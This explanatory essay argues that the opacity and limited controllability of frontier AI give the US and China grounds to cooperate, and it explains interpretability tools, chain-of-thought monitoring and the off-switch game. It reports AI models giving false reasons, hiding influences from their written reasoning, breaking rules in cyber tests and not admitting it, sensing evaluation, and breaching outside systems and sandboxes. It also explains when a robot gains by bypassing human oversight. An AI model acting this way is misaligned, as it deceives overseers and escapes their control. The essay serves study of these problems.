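# Interpretability and controllability as grounds for international AI cooperation

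## The argument and the terms it uses

Interpretability is the degree to which people can work out from an AI model's internals why it produces its outputs. Controllability is the ability of the people responsible for an AI system to direct, correct and stop it. The most advanced systems fall short on both, and some officials and researchers argue that this endangers all countries and so gives even rival states a reason to cooperate. They mostly have in mind the United States and China, the two leading AI powers.

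Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, gave a short version of the argument in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (May 2026). Some of the shared risks he listed are technical, namely loss of control over advanced AI systems, the limited interpretability of large models, and "hallucinations", which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Others come from how people use AI, and include risks to biosecurity, help for terrorist groups, and deepfakes that weaken social trust. In Sun's view, all of these risks cross national boundaries and no country can deal with them effectively alone. He suggested that if the two governments started from these risks, they might come to see each other less as "technological competitors" and more as "co-risk bearers", and could find practical work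 to do together even while they compete. He was writing mainly about civilian AI. On military AI, he advised the two sides to build on principles they already accept, since neither will readily open its nuclear and other strategic forces to the other.

The argument has American advocates too. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that neither side can safely race ahead without engaging the other on the grave risks to security. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, went further and urged the two governments to discuss ways of moderating the speed of AI development. It based its case on self-interest, arguing that the two sides need not trust each other as long as both understand how much they stand to lose.

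### The six premises

Laid out in full, the reasoning behind such statements has six premises.

1. People cannot adequately explain frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The engineers who build one know in general how it works, but often cannot tell why it gave one answer and not another.
2. People cannot reliably control these models. Developers cannot be sure that a model will do what they intend, or that they could correct or stop it if it did something else.
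3. The resulting harm crosses borders. A failure in one country can hurt people in another that had no part in building the system.
4. Rival governments see this, and it changes what is in their interest. A government that might otherwise welcome a competitor's accident now expects to suffer from it.
5. The rivals can do something useful together without arming each other. Some joint work lowers the danger and does not hand over militarily or commercially valuable knowledge.
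6. Each rival can check what the other does, or the two can build enough confidence to go ahead without checking.

The argument is meant to show that rival states, above all the United States and China, have good reason to cooperate on AI safety while still competing over AI in other respects.

People who disagree with different steps of the argument favor different policies. Someone who accepts that the danger is real and crosses borders, but doubts that it changes what rivals want, will advise each country to make its own systems safe and perhaps to stay ahead of the others. Someone who accepts that rivals have a common interest, but thinks all useful safety work also strengthens a competitor, will want that work done at home. A government may agree with everything up to premise 5 and still refuse to sign an agreement because it cannot know whether the other side would keep its word.

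Premises 1 and 2 are easy to confuse, but they need separate support. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it acts, and meteorologists can explain a hurricane in detail without being able to change its course. Developers might still be able to reliably direct and switch off a model that nobody can explain. But opacity makes control harder to establish in advance, because developers have to judge a model by the behaviour they happen to have seen. The White House made this connection in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, calling the inner workings of frontier systems "poorly understood" and adding that this can make it hard to predict what any particular system will do (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025).

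Policy documents often pair interpretability with explainability, which is the capacity to give a user, an auditor or a regulator reasons for a system's output. A bank may be able to tell a customer which facts counted against a loan application even if nobody at the bank has looked inside the model that scored it. Premise 1 concerns the model's internals. Comparisons between countries can easily miss this distinction. For example, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) treats a lack of interpretability and a lack of explainability as one category in its comparison of 44 American and Chinese government and company documents, collected in April 2024. It reports moderate overlap. Writers in both countries acknowledged the problem, but the Chinese writers emphasized it as an inherent difficulty of AI, while the American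 writers were more hopeful that governance mechanisms could address it.

Premises 1 and 2 are technical. Researchers can test them by examining models and trying to steer them, and the answer does not depend on which government asks. Premise 3 is also largely technical, because it depends on what an AI system connected to the internet can reach and how easily copies of a model can spread. Premise 4 is political because it concerns what governments believe, what they want, and what they expect of each other.

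Premises 5 and 6 are partly technical and partly political. Engineers can estimate whether a piece of safety research would cause capability spillover, meaning that it would also make AI systems more powerful or help a rival to do so, but how much spillover to accept is a political decision. Engineers can also build tools for verification, which means checking that another party's claims about its AI systems or activities are true, but governments must decide whether to let the other side use them. Governments that are unwilling to do so can instead adopt confidence-building measures, which reduce fear and misreading between rivals without limiting what either may build. One example is the direct line for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up, as Khaleej Times reported in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

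Much of the disagreement is about the political premises. A commentator on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries, observed that shared worries about losing control of AI have rarely led to practical cooperation, because each side first asks whether a proposal would advantage the other. The Center for American Progress noted similar doubts among American critics, who expect that China would not negotiate in good faith and that nobody could monitor or enforce an agreement.

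Opacity also complicates relations between the two states more directly. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Sun's centre, argued that as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to interpret, governments may find it harder to tell a technical malfunction from a deliberate attack, and that this doubt could be destabilising in a crisis. If so, the rivals would have something to discuss even if no AI system ever escaped human control. The commentator on China-US Focus was less hopeful, arguing that such an opaque technology makes the other side's intentions difficult to verify and so deepens the mistrust that cooperation would have to overcome.

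### Why nobody writes a model's behaviour

The two technical premises can sound odd to anyone who thinks of software as a list of instructions. In a conventional program, a person has written every rule, so if a tax calculator gives the wrong figure, a programmer can look for the faulty line and change it. An AI model also needs some ordinary code to run, but that code is much the same whether the model is writing a poem or planning a journey. The model's behavior depends on a vast collection of numbers that no person chose.

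Those numbers belong to a neural network, a large arrangement of simple calculating units stacked in layers. The units go by the name of neurons, after the brain cells that loosely inspired them. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by another number that sets the strength of that connection, adds up the results and passes on a new number. For inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, its output is

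y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where f is a simple fixed function, for instance one that replaces any negative total with zero, and b is a constant. The multipliers w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, and a large model has billions of them. A single neuron is trivial to understand. The difficulty comes from the number of neurons and from the way they work in combination. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, give the example of a network that processes images: its first layers may respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. No programmer tells the network to look for edges.

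Training sets the weights. A language model typically begins with random weights, so its first outputs are gibberish. The developers feed it passages of text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. An algorithm compares this guess with the word that followed, works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. According to Bengio and colleagues, this first stage of training, called pre-training, repeats the process over billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The processing power used in training is called compute.

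A second stage, post-training, shapes the model for use. Developers may train it further on a specialised collection, such as radiological images, or reward it for outputs that people prefer and penalise it for those they dislike. A person marks an answer as good or bad and the algorithm alters the weights accordingly, but even at this stage nobody decides what any particular weight should be or what it should stand for. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states that the company's researchers design the rules of training and that the specific behaviours emerge from it.

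*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. Researchers found that the model runs separate calculations in parallel. One estimates the rough size of the answer, another works out the last digit precisely, and together they give 95. Nobody at Anthropic designed this method. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the units, carry the one and add the tens. The researchers thought it had probably learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, and had developed its way of doing arithmetic separately.

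After training, a model is in practice a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can run and alter the model. Some developers keep their weights private and let customers use the model over the internet. Others publish them for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterwards. Premise 3 depends partly on this, because a copied model works equally well in another country.

Companies usually build a model into a larger system before they sell it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, web access and other components to a model such as GPT-5. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal with little human oversight. The user states the goal in ordinary language, and the model proposes a first step, such as searching the web or running code. Surrounding software, called scaffolding, carries out that step and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next one.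 This repeats until the agent finishes the task, gives up or reaches a limit.

Premise 2 matters more for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot's error is only text until a person acts on it, but an agent with the right permissions can delete files, move money or send messages before anyone has looked. Most such errors are ordinary malfunctions that somebody notices and fixes. Loss of control is much more serious. It means that an AI system acts outside anyone's effective direction and that regaining control is very difficult or impossible. Premise 2 covers everything from malfunctions to loss of control, but Sun and the Center for American Progress have loss of control in mind when they call for the two governments to talk.

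### Coordination, collaboration and cooperation

The conclusion of the argument is about cooperation, a word that stretches from a shared sentence in a communiqué to a shared laboratory. Scholars do not agree on how to divide it up; the usage here follows Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

Cooperation covers both coordination and collaboration. Coordination means that several parties acknowledge common views or agree on common aims, then pursue those aims independently and in parallel. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, for example, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed that they intended to guide the development and use of AI for good, but they did not set up a joint effort to do so. Collaboration means that the parties do the work together, as the American and British AI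 Safety Institutes did in a joint exercise in safety research and testing.

The two forms put different weight on premises 5 and 6. If Washington and Beijing each promised to publish their latest research on keeping AI under human control, as the Center for American Progress proposes, that would be coordination. Neither would need access to the other's laboratories, and each could decide exactly what to release, but neither could easily tell whether the other was holding back its most important results. If the two governments tested a model together, each would see at least part of the other's work directly. Each would also learn something about how the other tests, and possibly about what the other's models can do.

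## What it means to explain an AI model, and how far the methods reach

Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loan applications. The model refuses one, and when the applicant asks why, it writes that her income is too low for the sum she wants. This explanation is clear and plausible but false, because her postcode was the deciding factor and the model would have refused her at twice the income. Transparency and predictability, as well as explainability and interpretability, are relevant to what went wrong.

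Explainability is the easiest to satisfy, since the bank has a reason to give and could meet a rule that demanded only an understandable one. Interpretability depends on whether anyone could work out from the model's internals that the postcode was responsible. Transparency is disclosure about how a system was made and tested. The bank could accurately publish the model's name, a description of its training data and its scores on bias tests, and the applicant would still not know why it refused her. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked governments for this kind of transparency, with companies disclosing their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. He thought it was too early to require interpretability inspections, because it was unclear what companies should have to do.

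Predictability means being able to say in advance what a model will do. A clerk who has watched a thousand decisions may forecast refusals quite well without knowing how the model reaches them. Forecasting what a new model will be capable of is harder. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports the company's own scores for how well its successive models predict text, where lower is better. The score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. Strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged at that level, though it had not been at all clear beforehand that they would.

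In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a laboratory setup similar to the loan case. They trained 720 versions of a small open model with two billion weights to read ten facts and answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car. Each version followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. They trained some versions to give the true reason for their answers, some to give no reason, and others to give a confident reason that cited only facts the rule did not use. A second AI model then saw ten of a version's decisions and had to predict the rest.

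With only the ten decisions, the second model was right about 75% of the time. True reasons raised its accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8%. With false reasons, its accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 75.0% without them. That difference could be due to chance, but the false reasons still misled the second model, which attributed decisions to the irrelevant facts 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% for random guessing. A fluent reason is therefore useful only to someone who has independent grounds to trust it. Interpretability research looks for those grounds inside the model.

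### Probes and features

As a model works through a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which researchers call its activations. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with every word. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to brain activity, and they are about as hard to interpret.

A probe is the simplest tool for reading a model's activations. Researchers collect activations from examples they have already labelled, such as loan applications from rich and poor districts, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. The result is a single score, which is high if the labelled property is probably present. Researchers count false alarms and misses on examples they did not use for fitting. A probe can also find a property that the model does not use. The model processes the whole application,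 so a probe may well find the postcode in its activations even if the postcode had no effect on the decision. To check, researchers shift the activations in the direction that the probe has found and see whether the decision changes.

Probes take little enough computation to run while a model is working. OpenAI uses them as the first layer of its monitoring, and other AI models then examine the monitored model's reasoning and actions, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026). But a probe can find only what somebody thought to look for and had examples of.

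Sparse autoencoders do not need a list of properties in advance. Researchers had hoped to read a model neuron by neuron, but Amodei recounts that most neurons turned out to respond to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. A model can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them, an arrangement known as superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes the activations h from one layer, turns them into a much longer list of features f in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. In the common version, training minimises

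‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

where ĥ is the rebuilt copy. The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The output for any given word is a handful of active features. A person or another AI model labels each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. Some of the labels are surprisingly subtle. One feature that Anthropic found stands for musical genres that express discontent.

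The rebuilt copy may differ from the original, in which case some of the activity belongs to no feature. The label may also be wrong. Researchers test a label by turning the feature up or down. When Anthropic amplified a feature labeled as the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the label was right.

The larger problem is that the methods find only some of a model's concepts. Amodei reported over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model of its day, and guessed that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. If that guess is right, the researchers had found about 3% of them at best. Nor can anyone tell which ones are missing. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the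 gaps in sparse autoencoders as unpredictable. An inspector who finds no feature for deceit, for example, has therefore learned little about whether the model deceives.

### From Dallas to Austin

Features show which concepts are active in a model, and circuit tracing tries to show how one concept leads to another. Researchers first build a replacement model, in which sparse features stand in for part of the original network. They then give it a prompt and get a graph that applies only to that prompt. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes these graphs in detail. The points of the graph are the words of the prompt, the active features and the candidates for the next word. Each arrow has a number that estimates how much one point contributed to the next.

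Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, and Texas and "capital" together activate Austin. The model could also have given the same answer by memorising a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

Researchers can tell the difference by testing the graph against the original model. The number on each arrow is the activity of the sending feature multiplied by the strength of the connection. In an invented example, the Texas feature has an activity of 2 and a connection to Austin of 0.6, so it contributes 1.2. If "capital" contributes 1.5 and a direct link from Dallas contributes 0.3, Austin's total is 3.0. According to the graph, switching off Texas should therefore lower Austin's score by 1.2, or two fifths. If the score hardly moves when researchers switch off Texas in the original model, the path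 exists only in the replacement.

In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic ran a more demanding check by swapping the Texas concepts for California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". So the model very probably used the traced path for this question. But Anthropic also reported that even on short prompts the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a few dozen words. An agent working on software may process many thousands of words in an afternoon.

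Researchers are now trying to hand that labour to AI. *ADAG* (2026) groups features that play similar roles and has a language model describe each group and check the description. The paper treats such automation as necessary for circuit tracing to be practical on larger models. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling of single features. This should save a great deal of time, but it adds a second model whose mistakes somebody has to catch.

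Zhong and colleagues tested the tools on their 720 models. Where a model gave no reasons or false ones, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing brought no reliable improvement over the ten sample decisions alone. Simpler methods, which estimate how much the decision would shift if each fact changed slightly, added three to five percentage points. When the researchers examined why the other tools failed, they found that the features mostly reflected which facts the model had been given and revealed little about which ones it had used. At separating used facts from unused ones, the simpler methods scored above 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, while sparse autoencoders scored about 0.5. A bank using sparse autoencoders might learn that its model had registered both a loan applicant's income and postcode, but not which one had affected the decision.

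Every method failed on rules that used four facts, scoring between 57% and 61%. An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 variations and gained another point or two. The paper argues that tools that struggle in such an easy setting are unlikely to work in a real audit. That seems fair but not certain, because the models were tiny by current standards and the rules were artificial. A small model may store a newly taught rule less cleanly than a large one stores a concept it has encountered millions of times.

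### Turning activations into sentences

The method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026 gets round the labelling problem by producing sentences directly. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One receives the activations from a single point in a text and writes a description of them. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt version is close to the original, and the researchers report how close it is as

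1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

Scores range from 0 for a worthless description to 1 for a perfect copy. The systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions missed between a fifth and two fifths of the variation.

This training doesn't reward a description for being true or even readable. The two copies could have developed a private code, so the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score dropped only slightly, which suggests that the descriptions conveyed information through the ordinary meaning of their words. The researchers also tested whether changing a description would change the model's behaviour. The model was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description suggested that it was already planning to end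 on "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description around a mouse, converted it back into activations and inserted the difference into the model. This worked roughly half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

The descriptions also contain many false statements, and longer training did not reduce them. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions for several neighbouring words. These findings come from statements about the model's input, which anyone can check against the text, but there is nothing to check a description against when it attributes a suspicion or a plan to the model.

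Even so, the method has been useful in checks before release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to that language long before the model started writing in it, as if the model had assumed the user was a foreign speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies. In another test, they gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and circuit tracing supported this.

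In both cases the researchers took a hypothesis from the descriptions and confirmed it by other means, as they recommend doing with this method. They also checked the descriptions when studying whether Opus 4.6 could tell that it was being tested. In one safety test, the descriptions included a suspicion of being tested, but the model's written reasoning did not. To see whether the descriptions would include this suspicion for any transcript, the researchers ran the method on 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work. It flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing tests.

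### Reading the model's own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is the easiest material to inspect because it is readable text. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring it for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend such monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to use it may be fragile.

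As in the loan case, a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer or put something else in its place. Researchers usually test for this error by asking a question once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint had an effect, and faithful reasoning should mention it. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reviews the results. In Anthropic's test of April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false arguments for those answers.

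These percentages may be too harsh. Exame also describes a July 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who argue that a clue can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. This is a good criticism of the hint test, but the applicant still needs an explanation that mentions the postcode.

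Asking the model afterwards works no better. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity exercises each and found that all five sometimes broke the rules. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that when the testers asked, the models identified their own conduct as wrong less than half the time. AISI does not think they were trying to deceive anyone. The Claude model's description of its own arithmetic as the method taught in school also suggests that a model can give a false account without lying.

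In many cases, outsiders also cannot see the reasoning itself. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI companies make available to their customers, reports that OpenAI shows summaries of its models' reasoning but withholds the original text, and that several of Anthropic's newest models omit the reasoning unless the customer changes a setting. A regulator would need the company's help to read the full reasoning.

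Visible reasoning is also becoming less informative. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from admittedly imperfect measures that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

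### Amodei's deadline

Amodei's 2025 essay described a race between interpretability and the growing power of AI models. It contained a company goal and a personal bet, which people sometimes confuse. The goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei's bet was that sometime between 2030 and 2035 it would become a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced AI, a sort of "MRI for AI".

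As of December 2026, the first date is either weeks or a year away, depending on whether "by" means the start or the end of the year. To show that Anthropic had met the goal, someone would need to test the tools on a broad collection of known problems and report the share they found and the number of false alarms. In existing trials, auditors have searched a model for a flaw that colleagues planted in it, and some of the successful teams used interpretability tools. But a planted flaw is only one kind of problem, and the published measurements of coverage and accuracy fall far short of "most" and "reliably".

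Companies use interpretability alongside other ways of assessing their models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it judged the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations to be low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists interpretability research among the sources the company draws on, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors the same month. One of them, Goodfire, will place interpretability researchers inside the company to analyse its models' internals, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Two years earlier nobody could have made much use of such access, so Amodei was right about the direction, but his timetable for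 Anthropic's goal looks too optimistic.

### Whether anyone needs a full explanation

A sceptic may reply that none of this matters much. Trials can show that a medicine such as aspirin works and is safe enough before anyone knows its mechanism. Amodei himself notes that people understand economies and snowflakes in principle but not in detail. On this view, there is no reason to hold AI to a higher standard.

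For some purposes, nobody needs to examine the model's internals. The bank can expose the false reason by resubmitting the application with a different postcode and seeing whether the decision changes. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues found that where models gave true reasons, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. Testing from outside is often enough when a decision is narrow and repeatable and somebody knows what to vary.

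The comparison with medicine does not hold for general-purpose models. A pill in the pharmacy is the same as the pill in the trial, and doctors prescribe it at a known dose for a known complaint. A frontier model goes to millions of people who use it for things that no tester tried, and its developer may replace it within months. Unlike a drug, a model may also suspect that it is being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicions of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model did. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic thinks this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. If a model may act differently when it suspects a test, good test results are weaker evidence, and examining the model's internal workings becomes more valuable.

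Premise 1, that people cannot adequately explain frontier models, is true at the end of 2026 in the sense that nobody can explain them well enough to rule out a dangerous tendency. The argument for cooperation needs no stronger claim. Researchers can explain some behavior. They have traced how a model gets from Dallas to Austin, and have followed a strange habit back to the faulty data that caused it. Existing tools can sometimes reveal a problem, but none can yet show that a model is free of one, which is what a government would want to know about a rival's most powerful system or its own. Most of the evidence comes from American models. The one Chinese model in these tests, DeepSeek R1, also left out the clue more often than not. Developers in both countries train the same kind of network in much the same way, so there is little reason to expect either side's models to be easier to explain.

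## What it means to control an AI system, and how control fails

A government could tolerate a model that nobody can explain if somebody could always control it. Control requires the ability to direct, correct and stop the system. Directing it means getting it to pursue the goals and respect the limits that people set. Correcting it means changing its behaviour after a mistake so that the mistake does not recur. Stopping it means ending its activity, including anything it has started on other computers.

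Different people hold these capacities. A user who asks an agent to tidy a shared folder can direct it, stop it by closing the program, and tell it to restore any files it wrongly deleted. But she cannot retrain it, and it may make the same mistake for the next customer. Its developer can retrain it, decide what it will refuse to do, and withdraw it. After its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the research model involved and cut off its own researchers' access. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot retrain or withdraw the copies other people hold, or cut off access to them.

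A state mostly controls AI through the companies under its jurisdiction. In June 2026 the American government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Anthropic had to suspend access until the government lifted the controls. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would create a way to shut down dangerous models, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Neither power extends to a model running in China. Governments also use "control" in other senses. Chinese official texts may call a technology "controllable" because no foreign supplier can cut it off, and agreements on weapons use "human control" for the rule that a person must make certain decisions.

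A model can therefore be under one party's control but not another's. When an agent refuses to help its user commit fraud, it is following its developer's rules instead of the user's instructions. If someone steals a model, the thief controls it and the developer does not.

### What counts as losing control

The second *International AI Safety Report* uses "loss of control" strictly to mean that nobody directs the system and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The stolen model would not qualify, because the thief directs it. An agent that ran outside anyone's control for a weekend before engineers shut it down would not qualify either.

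The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower bar. It covers the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. These are nearly the same capacities, but the loss need not be lasting. A model that ignored its limits in one run out of ten might well meet this definition. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a scale instead of a single threshold. At level 5, the control mechanisms have failed, corrective measures do not work, and there is large-scale harm with few ways to contain it.

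These differences would matter to two governments that had promised to warn each other of incidents. Under the European wording, they could report an agent that broke out of a test but did no damage, whereas under the stricter wording they would have nothing to report until it was too late to do much. A scale reduces this problem, provided both governments grade incidents the same way.

Loss of control could be sudden, for example if an agent copied itself to computers its developer does not own and kept running there. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks a gradual loss is more likely, as models gain influence over social, economic and official decisions. Suppose an electricity company lets an AI system balance its grid and, over ten years, loses the staff who could do it by hand. The company could still switch the system off, but doing so would black out a city. An emergency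 line between governments could help with a sudden loss, but a gradual loss may never produce an incident to report.

Loss of control could also begin with an accident or a deliberate release. A person might set an agent loose with instructions to spread and avoid shutdown. The agent would at first do what that person wanted, but eventually even they might be unable to recall it. If the weights are public, the developer's careful training offers little protection, because whoever releases the agent can train the caution out. Access to the weights then matters more than the quality of the developer's testing. An accident and a deliberate release can also look alike from the outside, and Xiao Qian has raised this difficulty of telling a malfunction from an attack.

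### Explanation without control, and control without explanation

People can both explain and control an airliner's autopilot. Engineers wrote its rules and can trace a movement of the aircraft back to one of them, and the pilot can disconnect the autopilot with a button.

People can fully understand a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and still be unable to control it. Security researchers analyzed the Conficker worm soon after it appeared in 2008 and published detailed accounts of how it worked. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw it exploited. The worm still infected millions of computers and was circulating years later, because no one could shut it down on all of them.

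People can also control a system they cannot interpret. A factory might use a neural network to check photographs of bolts and reject the faulty ones. Nobody can say why it rejected a particular bolt, but a worker can still control it because it can only push bolts off a belt, it cannot stop the worker from cutting its power, and the worker can sort the bolts by hand.

An autonomous agent built on a frontier model is opaque, like the bolt sorter, but has none of these restraints unless somebody imposes them. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the *International AI Safety Report* regards autonomous systems as particularly risky because they make it difficult for people to intervene and limit the damage. The agent's developer could make it more like the bolt sorter by taking away its permissions, but customers pay for those permissions.

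Explanation makes each of the three capacities more useful. An off switch helps only if the operator knows when to use it. In 2018 the crew of Lion Air Flight 610 had cut-off switches that would have disabled the software pushing their aircraft's nose down, but nobody had told them about the software, although its engineers understood it. Explanation also helps with correction. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, Anthropic traced the habit to faulty training examples and so knew what to repair. Without that explanation, the company could have penalised the Russian answers and hoped that this also removed the cause.

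### The off-switch game

An off switch also has to keep working, and a capable machine might have a reason to disable it. Even a machine with no survival instinct could have this reason, because it cannot finish almost any task once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The shutdown problem is how to build a machine that lets people switch it off but does not switch itself off. A 2015 attempt to solve this by adjusting a machine's goals could at best make the machine indifferent between disabling the switch and pressing it.

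*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, while the robot has only probabilities for it and aims to do what is best for her. The robot can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch it off. Being switched off is worth 0, whether she or the robot does it.

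Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person blocks it whenever it is bad. On average,

acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting improves the robot's expected result by 4, which is the expected loss that the person prevents (0.4 × 10). Her choice whether to press the switch gives the robot information it lacks. If she presses it, the action must have been bad, and a robot that wants what is best for her has no reason to object.

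This incentive shrinks as the robot becomes surer of itself. If p is the probability that the action is good, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p. As long as p is at least one half, the gain from waiting is therefore

10p − (20p − 10) = 10(1 − p)

That is 4 when p is 0.6, 1 when p is 0.9, and 0.1 when p is 0.99. It is zero when the robot is completely certain, because the robot then has nothing to learn from the person. Even the smallest drawback to asking, such as a delay, is then enough to make it go ahead without her.

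People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 10(p − e) and the gain from waiting falls to 10(1 − p − e). The robot should therefore wait only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. If her error rate is 10%, a robot that is 60% sure the action is good still gains 3 by waiting, but one that is 95% sure loses 0.5 and would do better by bypassing her.

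Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a more general version for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the person's ability to tell good actions from bad. If she presses the switch at random, π′ is zero and only the loss from her interference remains.

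Sometimes the robot should bypass the person. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain has the same incentive to bypass the person as one that is rightly certain, and the game provides no way to distinguish them.

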